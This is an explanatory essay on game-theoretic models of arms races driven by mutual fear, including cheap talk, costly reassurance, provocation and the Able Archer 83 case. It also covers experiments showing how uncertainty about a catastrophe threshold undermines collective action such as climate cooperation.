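Doubt about whether a rival wants restraint can cause harm even when the rival almost certainly does. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) analyse two governments that each have only a tiny chance of being hostile. Under one condition, both governments always race, although both reason correctly and would have preferred that neither raced.

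Schelling described this kind of reasoning informally in 1960, using the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

### A chain that starts with one government in twenty

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, two governments decide at the same moment whether to race, by building new weapons, or hold back. Building the weapons lowers a government's payoff by $c$, which can reflect money spent, neglected goals at home and moral reluctance. Each government knows its own $c$ but not the other's, and can't use its own to estimate the other's. Suppose, for example, that a government loses 10 if it holds back while the other races, and gains 0.4 if it races alone. Its payoffs are then as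 follows.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Race** | 0.4 − c | −c |

Suppose also that costs range evenly from 0 to 8. A government with a cost below 0.4 is hostile, because racing pays it more whatever the other does. That describes 5% of governments. The other 95% have the preferences of a stag hunt. The required confidence depends on the government's cost:

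$$p^*=\frac{10-c}{9.6}.$$

A government with a cost of 0.5 must be 99% sure that the other will show restraint. With a cost of 4 it must be 62.5% sure, and with a cost of 8 only 21% sure.

Since hostile governments always race, neither government can be more than 95% sure that the other will hold back. Governments that need to be more than 95% sure before they hold back therefore race too, which brings the share that races to 11%. Both governments can work this out, so neither can now be more than 89% sure. Governments that need to be more than 89% sure then race as well, and so on.

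| Share certain to race so far | Highest possible confidence in the other's restraint | Share that races after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 11% |
| 11% | 89% | 18% |
| 18% | 82% | 27% |
| 27% | 73% | 37% |
| 37% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 65% | 35% | 82% |
| 82% | 18% | 100% |

By the last step, even the most reluctant government can't reach the 21% it needs. If only one government in a thousand were hostile, the chain would take 24 steps instead of eight, but it would still reach every government.

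Baliga and Sjöström give the general condition for this. Let $F(c)$ be the share of governments with a cost of $c$ or less, and let $d$ be the loss from holding back alone, which is larger than any government's cost of racing. The game has only one equilibrium, in which every government races, if

$$F(c)\,d \;\geq\; c \quad\text{for every possible cost } c.$$

If a government with cost $c$ expects every government with a lower cost to race, its expected loss from holding back is $F(c)d$. If it races, it incurs $c$ and has some chance of the small gain from racing alone. When $F(c)d$ is at least $c$ for every cost in the range, the same reasoning applies at each step and leads every government to race. In the example, $F(c)d$ is $1.25c$, so the condition holds.

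The chain requires some governments that are almost hostile, and others that are almost as suspicious as those. Suppose that 5% of governments are hostile, as before, but nearly all the rest have costs between 3 and 8. The most suspicious of these needs to be 73% confident and can be about 95% confident, so it can hold back, and so can all the others. Everyone racing is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

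*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows that governments that would never race can also stop the chain. If costs run from 0 to 12 and the gain from racing alone is 0.6, 5% of governments are still hostile. But one in six has a cost above 10 and would hold back even if it were sure the other would race. The chain then ends with 23% of governments racing.

The race happens even though both governments share an accurate model of the payoffs and of the odds that the other is hostile. They lack only each other's private cost, and revealing one government's cost can be enough to prevent the race. In the first example, if one government's cost became public and was above 0.88, as it is for 89% of governments, that government and any non-hostile rival could both hold back in equilibrium. The rival would know the government's cost, and the government would only have to accept a 5% risk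 that the rival was hostile.

How far this applies to real states depends on how their preferences vary. In 1997, the political scientist Andrew Kydd published a model with only two kinds of state, greedy ones and ones that seek security. According to Baliga and Sjöström, the chain can't start in his model if greedy states are rare enough, because no nearly greedy states exist to continue it. Game theory can't determine whether real governments differ by degrees or fall into a few distinct groups.

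### Doubt about a shared fact

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the two governments' costs are unrelated. In a global game, by contrast, everyone's payoffs depend on the same uncertain fact, and each player receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of it. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant action as the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero. In a stag hunt like the running example, restraint is risk-dominant only if the required confidence is below one half.

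*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through an investment example that also fits two laboratories. Let $\theta$ measure how worthwhile restraint is. A laboratory gets $\theta$ if both hold back, $\theta-1$ if it alone holds back and 0 if it races, so the required confidence that the other will hold back is $1-\theta$. Whatever the other does, a laboratory races if $\theta$ is below 0 and holds back if $\theta$ is above 1. Between 0 and 1 the laboratories are in a stag hunt, with its usual two equilibria if both know $\theta$ exactly.

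Now suppose each laboratory sees only its own estimate of $\theta$, with a typical error of 0.1. A laboratory with an estimate just above 0 fears that the other has an estimate below 0 and will race, so it races too. This reasoning rules out restraint for estimates below about 0.15, then below about 0.25, and so on upwards. Confidence in restraint spreads downwards in the same way from estimates above 1, at which a laboratory will certainly hold back. The two processes meet at one half. A laboratory with an estimate of exactly one half thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it is 50% confident that the other will hold back, which is the minimum it needs to hold back itself.

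The same thing happens however small the error is. The running example has a required confidence of two thirds, so if it were part of a global game with very accurate signals, both laboratories would race even if both were almost certain that they were in a stag hunt.

Baliga and Sjöström's game can give a worse result than a global game with accurate signals. Two governments that each have a cost of 7 need only 31% confidence in each other's restraint to hold back. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant, and they would hold back in the global game. In the first arms race example they race, because no government is certain to hold back and so confidence has no starting point from which to spread and counter the fear.

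Morris and Shin also found that players don't need to work through all these levels of belief. In a large group with payoffs of this kind, a player can treat every possible share of others holding back as equally likely and choose the best response. This leads to the same action as the full reasoning, so the player doesn't need an explicit model of the others, although that action may well be racing. The prediction is less dependable in games with more players and actions. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, these games still have a single outcome when signals are almost exact, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors in the signals.

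### Messages that cost nothing

Two governments caught in the chain of fear might try talking to each other. One objection is that a government gives up nothing by sending a message and isn't bound by it. Each government wants the other to hold back, whatever it intends to do itself, so it seems that both would send the same friendly message and neither would learn anything. The same objection applies to a treaty that no court can enforce.

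Baliga and Sjöström show that messages can be informative anyway. Before choosing, each government says either "Dove" or "Hawk". In the arrangement that works, the toughest and the most peaceful governments say Dove, and only those in between say Hawk. Having tough governments say Hawk and peaceful ones say Dove doesn't work, because a government that admitted to being tough would alarm the other. In the first example, with 5% of governments hostile, the groups are as follows.

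| Group | Share of governments | Message | Choice after two Dove messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough, including all hostile ones | 19% | Dove | Race |
| Fairly tough | 17% | Hawk | Does not arise |
| Peaceable | 64% | Dove | Hold back |

If both governments say Hawk, both hold back, because only fairly tough governments say Hawk, and they are willing to hold back if the other will. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both race. After two Dove messages, each government knows that the other is either peaceable or very tough, and is 77% sure that it is peaceable. That is enough for every peaceable government to hold back, since none needs to be even 75% sure. Two Dove messages rule out the fairly tough governments, so fear can't spread through them to the peaceable ones.

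Each group sends its message because it serves that group's interests:

- Very tough governments say Dove so that peaceable ones will hold back, and then race against them.
- Peaceable governments say Dove because saying Hawk would start a race with most of the governments they might meet.
- Fairly tough governments care most about doing the same as the other side. A government with a cost of 2 needs 83% confidence to hold back, so the 77% it would get from two Dove messages isn't enough. If it says Hawk, it will usually end up racing, but it will always know what the other is going to do.

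In this example, both governments hold back 44% of the time if they can talk, and never if they can't. The figure rises to 65% if 1% of governments are hostile, and to 86% if 0.1% are. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100% as the gain from racing alone, and with it the share of hostile governments, approaches zero. But the improvement is slow, and in this example the arrangement stops working once more than about 7.6% of governments are hostile. The governments must also expect each other to take the messages seriously, because there is always another equilibrium in which both ignore them.

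Peaceable governments also have to accept that a very tough one will sometimes deceive them. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one and never meant to keep it. Their example of a fairly tough leader is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later negotiated successful arms control agreements. These examples illustrate the groups but don't test the model, since anyone can sort leaders into groups once the outcome is known.

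### Reassurance at a price

A government that can't win trust with words may win it with a gesture that requires sacrifice. According to the summary in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), Kydd argued in 2000 that trustworthy states can set themselves apart this way because they are more willing to take risks for peace.

For a gesture to be reassuring, a hostile actor must lose more by making it than a peaceable one would. Suppose Birch will hold back only if Alder first scraps some equipment. With the payoffs of the running example, a peaceable Alder gains 2 by replacing joint racing with joint restraint. A hostile Alder, which gets 5 from racing alone, gains 3 by tricking Birch into holding back. If both kinds of Alder lose the same amount by scrapping the equipment, the hostile one will accept any loss that the peaceable one would. But if the equipment is worth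 1 to an Alder that means to hold back and 4 to one that means to race, only the peaceable Alder will scrap it, so Birch can conclude that an Alder that does so is peaceable.

In a working paper, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov ask whether such gestures should be private or public. In their model, members of two groups meet in a stag hunt, generation after generation. A group is either normal or permanently hostile, and each person remembers one earlier meeting, sometimes wrongly. Someone who remembers a conflict can give up some of their own payoff to send the other side a private reassurance. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that these messages make conflicts less likely to start but don't shorten them, because a conflict ends only when somebody mistakes an attack for restraint. If that happens 10% of the time, a conflict lasts ten meetings on average.

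When a reassurance leaks to the public, later generations may keep the peace permanently if both sides hold back, or fight permanently if it fails. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels, unless the public would treat one success as a turning point.

The paper's argument about private messages has a gap. In its formula, a reassurance is worth more to someone who thinks the other group is probably normal. People who remember a peaceful meeting should therefore be more eager to send one than people who remember a conflict, but in the paper only those who remember a conflict do so. The formula also leaves out what a sender loses by holding back against a hostile group. The result about leaks is sounder. Hostile groups never hold back, so one public success proves that both groups are normal. After a public failure, each side may race simply because it expects the other to.

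### Provocation by a third party

A third party can also use public messages to start a race. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* describes an extremist who knows how reluctant his own government is to race and wants it to race anyway. All he can do is speak in public, and everyone knows what he wants. One of the paper's examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

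Their model only works if some governments would never race, as in the example where costs range from 0 to 12. The extremist speaks out only when his government's cost is between about 5.6 and 8.4, because such a government would otherwise hold back but can be frightened into racing. When the rival hears the provocation, it concludes that this government is about to race, and it races too unless it is among the sixth of governments that never would. The government expects this, so it races. Each side is right to fear the other, even though neither had any reason to race before the extremist spoke.

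The extremist does harm even when he says nothing, because the rival infers from his silence that the government is not in the persuadable group and is therefore more likely to be one that would race without any encouragement. In this example, both governments hold back 59% of the time without the extremist but only 14% of the time with him. They would be better off if both ignored him, and that is also an equilibrium, but neither can safely ignore him while it expects the other to react. A pacifist in the same position can't calm them, because everyone knows that he would send a calming message whatever his government was like.

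### When fear encourages restraint

All these chains require that one side's racing makes the other side keener to race. In a game of Chicken, it makes the other side less keen. Suppose racing takes 4 from a government's payoff whatever the other does, racing alone adds 6, and holding back while the other races takes away only 2. The government will then race only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race, so fear that the other is hostile gives it more reason to hold back.

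Baliga and Sjöström point out that uncertainty can then promote peace by restraining greed. It doesn't always do so, since a government that expects its rival to back down may become bolder. The effects of public messages change too. A provocateur loses his influence, but a pacifist can hold a peace rally that encourages the rival to take a harder line, which makes his own government back down.

A government may also not know which kind of opponent it faces. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction, and a large one that might attack it out of greed or fear. Suppose a greedy attacker would strike if it put the chance that the small country was armed below 30%, and a fearful one would strike if it put the chance above 60%. If both put it at 40%, neither attacks. An inspection that settled the matter would lead the greedy attacker to strike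 if the country was unarmed, and the fearful one to strike if it was armed.

### Able Archer 83

The NATO exercise Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, is a well-known case in which one side may have mistaken the other's intentions. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the exercise's scenario, in which fighting between proxies in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers, and the Soviet Union then captured Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. NATO's players asked to make limited use of nuclear weapons, then launched further simulated strikes on the morning of 11 November. According to *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (Unredacted, 2013), the exercise stopped there because there was nothing left to destroy.

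Much of the evidence for Soviet fear comes from a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified the review in 2015. It concluded that Soviet leaders "had changed their strategic thinking" and believed the United States was seeking an advantage over them, according to The World's *Declassified document shows how close US and Soviet Union came* (2015). The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reported that Soviet forces raised their alert levels during the exercise and lowered them when it ended. The review also gave weight to the reports of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain.

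American officials disagreed about what the Soviet Union believed. Some intelligence reports from 1983 and 1984 judged that Moscow did not expect a confrontation soon, despite its propaganda. Reagan came to think otherwise, writing that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published his remark. The National Security Archive (2013) also found that the exercise had at least four features that earlier exercises had lacked, although many later accounts described it as too routine to frighten anyone.

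The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The CIA's own 1984 review had played down the danger. The National Security Archive (2015) considers the 1990 review the strongest evidence that the danger was real, partly because it was based on unusually full access to American files.

Some historians doubt that there was a serious scare. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence programme meant to detect preparations for a surprise attack, was far from operational at the time. He also finds that the Warsaw Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. His findings may be compatible with the alert, because a military can raise its readiness as a precaution without its leaders expecting an attack. The alert is therefore weak evidence of what those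 leaders believed, and even full access to American files wouldn't settle the question.

If Miles is right, the case shows only that two suspicious alliances got through a tense month without fear starting to spread between them, whereas the 1990 review implies that it started to spread and then stopped. *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, published in The Conversation, reports that the American general Leonard Perroots chose not to respond to warnings that Soviet nuclear forces had gone on high alert. Moscow might have taken an American alert in response as confirmation of its fears.

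Baliga and Sjöström's model suggests one reason why such a chain might produce alerts but not an attack. Fear spreads to everyone only if acting on it does less harm than being caught unprepared. Raising an alert does a government little harm, so even a small suspicion can justify it. A nuclear first strike that invites retaliation may leave a government about as badly off as being struck first, so it would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense. Neither side in 1983 had an accurate picture of what the other believed. They may not have needed one to avoid a war that both expected to be ruinous, though they might have needed one to avoid the alert.

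## Why agreement about the danger matters: known and unknown thresholds

Actors that trust one another can still fail to cooperate if they don't know how much restraint is enough. Many shared dangers have a threshold beyond which the damage suddenly becomes catastrophic. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) argued that joint action depends less on knowing exactly how bad the catastrophe would be than on knowing where its threshold lies. He wrote mainly about climate change but also applied the argument to orbital debris, which may start a chain of collisions once there is enough of it, to the overuse of antibiotics, and to fish stocks that can become too small to recover.

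Barrett's theory implies that a treaty can easily keep countries on the safe side of a threshold if everyone knows where it is and crossing it would do far more harm than avoiding it costs. This is still true when the size of the damage is uncertain, but usually not when the location of the threshold is uncertain, even if every country has the same information.

### How a known threshold changes the game

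Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, turned the theory into a simple game. Each of ten players can buy up to 20 chips, which stand for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip anyone buys earns each of the ten players €0.05, which represents the benefit of slowing gradual climate change.

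Without a threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player who buys a cheap chip pays €0.10 and gets back only €0.05, so she earns the most by buying none. But the chip earns the group €0.50, and if all ten players bought all their cheap chips, each would be €4 better off.

Now suppose every player loses €15 unless the group buys at least 150 chips. An equal share is 15 chips, which cost a player €6 and earn her back €0.75, so her net cost is €5.25. If the other nine buy their shares, she would lose €15 by trying to save €5.25. If nobody else buys any, she can't reach 150 alone and should keep her money. The game now has two equilibria, and everyone prefers the one in which they all buy, as in a stag hunt. If she expects the others either all to buy their shares or all to buy nothing, she should buy hers only if she is more than 35% confident (5.25/15) that they will buy.

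Suppose next that the players know only that the loss will be between €10 and €20. Even the smallest possible loss is larger than €5.25, so a player who expects the others to buy their shares will still buy hers. As with the shared cost in the RAND model, the players' estimates of the loss don't have to match. Even a player who was sure the loss would be only €10 would need no more than 53% confidence that the others would buy their shares.

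### The dividing line

The situation is different if the players know how much they would lose but not how many chips they need. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the other nine players have bought 20 each, and the last player is deciding whether to buy her twentieth. If she doesn't buy it, she saves €1 and gives up €0.05, so she gains €0.95. She also raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average. Because the gain is larger than the cost, she doesn't buy it, and the same calculation applies to her other expensive chips.

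Every other player can make the same calculation. If all ten players stop after their cheap chips, the group has only 100 chips, catastrophe is practically certain, and even the cheap chips are no longer worth buying. Yet the twentieth chip was worth buying for the group, because it cost €1, earned the players €0.50 between them and saved them €1.50 in expected losses. The players are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they agree about the odds and nobody has made a mistake.

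A narrower range makes each chip count for more. Let $X$ be the loss from catastrophe, $c_B$ the price of an expensive chip, $b$ what a chip earns its buyer, and $R$ the width of the range of possible thresholds. Near the top of the range, leaving out one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by $1/R$. The player buys the chip if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

$$\frac{X}{R}\;\geq\; c_B-b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R\;\leq\;\frac{X}{c_B-b}=\frac{15}{0.95}\approx 15.8 .$$

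In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) describe a dividing line in how uncertain the threshold can be before players stop contributing. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, withholding a chip costs a player €1.50 on average, so she buys it. If the range is 20 chips wide, withholding it costs her €0.75 on average, so she doesn't.

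The formula also shows that the size of the damage matters once the threshold is uncertain. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the dividing line would be at 100 chips, and the players could coordinate even with the range from 100 to 200. Actors can tolerate more doubt about where a catastrophe begins if they expect it to be much worse than what they must give up to avoid it.

The line exists partly because the range ends abruptly. At 200 chips, everyone agrees that the danger has gone, which gives the players a definite total to aim for. If the odds faded out gradually instead, the last few chips would reduce the danger very little, and somebody would always be tempted to hold them back. Barrett found that coordination then normally fails, whether extreme thresholds are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely. An abrupt end therefore favours joint action, and most of the experiments tested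 that case.

### What groups did

Knowing the threshold doesn't help much if the players can't talk. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008), which Barrett describes, each of six students received €40 and chose in each of ten rounds whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below €120, each student had a 90% chance of losing all her remaining money. If each student paid €20 in total, the group would reach the target and each would keep €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody paid. But only five of the ten groups reached €120.

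Milinski and colleagues also varied the probability of loss, which changes whether the group should pay. At 50%, a player in a group that paid nothing would keep €20 on average, the same as if everyone had paid. At lower probabilities, the group would do better to pay nothing.

Barrett blames the five failures on the ban on communication, and two later experiments with almost the same rules support him. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) let players make non-binding proposals for the group's total before the first and sixth rounds, and all ten groups reached €120. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) let players make both non-binding proposals and non-binding personal pledges, and nine of ten groups reached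 A$120.

Barrett also explains why a treaty between the six players would hold. If one refused to sign, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them and leave the outsider to pay the last €36. The outsider would end up with about €4 whether it paid or not, compared with €20 if it had signed.

For the chip game, Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Before buying any chips, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips that she would buy herself, again without obligation. The group then played once for real money. Everyone watched a computerised spinning wheel settle whatever was uncertain. Ten groups played each version.

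| What the players knew | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The results fit the theory closely. The two failures with a known threshold each happened because one player bought far fewer chips than she had pledged. A group that aims exactly at a known threshold has no spare chips, so a single defection can make it fail. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance. The other four bought enough for a chance of between 7% and 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

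The 2014 experiment tested the dividing line by varying the width of the range. The second column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the figure a player compares with the €0.95 she saves by leaving out a chip.

| Possible thresholds | Expected loss from leaving out one expensive chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
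| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that behaviour changes sharply at the line. The outcomes did change sharply there. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain of success still had at least a 30% chance of it, whereas no group avoided catastrophe when the range was twice as wide. But the pledges became unreliable more gradually, and the drop from eight safe groups to four inside the line may also be real. That drop isn't statistically significant, but ten groups per version are too few to rule out a real effect.

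The results in the first and last rows are identical to those of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports them again, alongside results from ten new groups that faced no catastrophe. The new groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when there was a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. A danger whose threshold is unknown still encourages more restraint than no danger, though in this game it wasn't enough to prevent the catastrophe.

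### When even the odds are unknown

In the chip game, the players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Real actors often don't know the odds, which economists call ambiguity. Dannenberg and colleagues tested its effect with 180 students in groups of six, with ten groups playing each of three versions. In one version, the threshold was €120. In another, it could be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240, all equally likely. In the third, a student who didn't know the purpose of the task decided how many of 52 balls would carry each amount, and a ball drawn at the end set the threshold. The players knew the procedure but not what the student had chosen.

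Groups paid in €121 on average when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they didn't know the odds either. All ten groups reached €120 in the first version, two did in the second and none did in the third. The gap between the second and third versions is less certain than the other two gaps, because it isn't statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues control for the groups' initial proposals and first-round payments.

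Payments fell partly because uncertainty lowered the amount worth paying, and also because it tempted individuals to pay less than their share. In this game, players can lose only the money they haven't paid in, so the more they pay, the less they have left to protect. When the odds are known, a group maximises its expected earnings by paying about €100 and accepting a 46% chance of success. The groups paid almost exactly this on average, although self-interested players would have paid €40 at most. The chip game gives much clearer evidence of free riding, because the best total for the group rose from 150 to 200 when the threshold became uncertain, but the players bought half as many chips.

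### When a pledge predicts an act

Pledges in the chip game were good forecasts of what groups would buy when the threshold was known, but nearly useless when it was uncertain. With a threshold of 150, a typical group pledged 147 chips and bought 151. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, it pledged 158 and bought 77. Players who pledged more also tended to buy more under the known threshold (a correlation of 0.38), but Barrett and Dannenberg found no reliable connection under the uncertain threshold or in the game with no threshold.

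The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is known and a player convinces the others that she will buy 15 chips, she then wants to buy them, because her own €15 depends on it. She has no reason to mislead anyone. If the threshold is very uncertain, she wants the others to buy as many chips as possible whatever she does herself, so she has a reason to promise too much. The students' questionnaire answers fit this explanation. They mostly used pledges to announce what they intended to do when inside the dividing line, and to encourage others to buy when outside it. Some proposed fewer than 200 chips because they thought a lower figure would be more believable.

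When the threshold is known, talking can even help groups recover from an unequal start. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011) in which the software made three of six players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Groups that could not communicate afterwards tended to stay in this unequal pattern. When players could announce pledges, the richer ones, who had paid nothing, offered to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and far more groups reached the threshold.

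If the threshold is unknown, what an actor has already paid predicts its later payments better than its proposals do. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, the initial proposed totals averaged between €122 and €124 in all three versions, so nobody could have used them to predict how much the outcomes would differ. Within the ambiguous version, a group's later payments had a correlation of only 0.24 with its average proposal, but 0.78 with its first-round payments. The group that paid least overall (€26) paid €6 in the first round, while the group that paid most (€118) paid €14.

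Dannenberg and colleagues infer that early payments signal commitment because they cost the player money, much as a sacrifice can reassure a suspicious government. This is plausible but not proved, because a group with generous members would pay more in both early and later rounds even if no one reacted to anyone else. The players' accounts suggest that reactions did affect payments. Asked about fairness, 40% of those who faced unknown odds said they had paid less than planned because others paid little, compared with 25% of those who knew the odds and 3% of those who knew the threshold. When the threshold was known, the groups that started slowly caught up.

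This significantly complicates the claim that actors need explicit models of what others will do. Every player in the chip game explicitly told the others what she planned to do. These statements were useful only where the players already understood the danger well enough to have a reason to keep their word.

### Warnings that arrive late

Scientists can sometimes detect signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, which raises the hope that better information will move actors inside the dividing line in time. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played ten rounds in groups of six. In three of the four versions, the threshold could initially be anywhere between $0 and $240. In two of these, an unexpected warning halfway through narrowed the range.

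| What the players knew | Average paid by a group | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The less precise warning made no detectable difference. The more precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with ten groups per version, the improvement in the chance of success could still be luck. Only two of the ten groups given the more precise warning reached $132, the total that would have made them safe. Most groups aimed for $20 per player, and their proposals centred on a total of $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Reaching $132 would have required $22 per player.

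A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. In a 2026 follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same researchers recruited 750 adults online to play six versions of a game, with 25 groups of five in each. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90% of what remained if the group paid too little. Some groups began with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the range was really 135 to 165, or 145 to 155.

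These groups contributed much more after the warning, but most still didn't contribute enough. Of the groups that received the less precise warning, 28% reached 150 tokens, compared with 36% of those that received the more precise one. Groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200 reached 150 tokens 28% of the time. The warning did help groups reach the old target of 100 tokens. All the groups that received the more precise warning reached it, compared with 80% of those that received no warning.

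Timing probably explains part of the shortfall. The groups had been paying at a rate that suited the old range, which in the researchers' model means about 60 tokens by the halfway point. They then needed another 90, but the rules capped their payments in the remaining rounds at 100, so almost every player would have had to pay the maximum almost every time.

The 2026 experiment also shows that groups can fail even when they know the threshold. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known to be 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was known to be 150. The formula for required confidence may explain why. Suppose a player makes a single choice between paying an equal share and paying nothing, and expects the others either all to pay or all to refuse. With a threshold of 100, she keeps 20 tokens if everyone pays, 2 if only she pays and 4 if she pays nothing, so she needs to be at least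 11% confident that the others will pay. With a threshold of 150, she keeps 10, 1 or 4, and needs to be at least 33% confident. Both games have a safe equilibrium that everyone prefers, but the second requires three times as much confidence.

Players in this experiment made proposals and pledges twice, before the first and sixth rounds. The first set didn't reliably predict what a group would pay, but the second set did. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that governments should have to submit new climate pledges whenever a precise warning arrives. That seems sensible, but the result exaggerates how much better the later pledges were at predicting payments, because by then the players had already made half of the payments being predicted.

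### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

Actors can fail to avoid a threshold because they disagree about where it is, or because they share the same uncertainty about it and each gains by doing less. These problems have different remedies, and the experiments mostly concern the second.

Disagreement about the threshold can be enough to stop a group from preventing a catastrophe. Suppose that in the chip game five players are certain the threshold is 140, the other five are certain it is 160, and all of them know this. The first five see no point in the group buying more than 140 chips. If the others buy extra, the first five will buy fewer, because they think the group has more than it needs. The second five can buy at most 100 chips between them, so they can't reach 160 without help. They therefore consider the catastrophe unavoidable and buy nothing. The first five can't reach 140 on their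 own either, so nobody buys any chips. If all ten players had believed the threshold was 140, or all ten had believed it was 160, they could have coordinated.

This example supports the premise that actors' models must match, at least about where the threshold is. A scientific assessment that both sides accepted could solve the problem. A political agreement to aim for 160 would not, because the players who believed the threshold was 140 would still regard the last 20 chips as wasted.

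None of the experiments had this design. The players in the chip game all read the same instructions, answered questions to check that they had understood them, and faced the same odds, so they had the same understanding of the danger, but they still failed. The ambiguous version of Dannenberg and colleagues' game is a partial exception, since each player had to guess the odds and may have guessed differently. But nobody recorded the guesses, so we can't tell from the experiment whether disagreement did any harm.

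When actors share the same uncertainty about the threshold, more agreement won't help. Better science helps only if it narrows the range of possible thresholds enough to cross the dividing line. Otherwise the actors have to change the payoffs. With a threshold between 100 and 200, a player gains €0.95 by withholding a chip and loses €0.15 because the danger rises, so a penalty of €0.80 for each missing chip would remove the temptation. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures of this kind for the climate, such as restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty.

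Climate negotiators probably face both problems. They adopted a limit of 2°C in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord and attributed it to science, but a year later in Cancún they were considering 1.5°C. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the large polar ice sheets could become unstable at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Agreement on a target doesn't remove that uncertainty, and each country can still reason that its own emissions will hardly affect the odds of catastrophe.

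### From students to states

The students in Magdeburg had €15 at stake and played anonymously against people in identical positions. Governments differ in wealth and exposure to the danger, answer to voters and industries, and can threaten or pay each other. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that choosing numbers for a game that correspond to the real climate problem is extremely difficult.

The dividing line in the experiments, a range of 15.8 chips, has no equivalent in degrees or tonnes of carbon. The line depends on the ratio of the damage to the cost of the last bit of restraint, and that ratio could be far higher for a real catastrophe than in the laboratory. The experiments are good evidence that such a line can exist and that people behave differently on either side of it, but governments can't use them to work out which side they are on.

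The success rates don't transfer either, because they change with the rules. In Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 experiment, players could watch each other over ten rounds, and with an uncertain threshold they had an average 42% chance of success. The chance was almost zero in the chip game, which had a single round, even though its range of possible thresholds was relatively narrower. States deal with each other repeatedly, so the longer game is probably the better guide. Governments also differ in their attitudes to risk. Most of the students in the chip game were averse to risk, but Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that this affected what they did.

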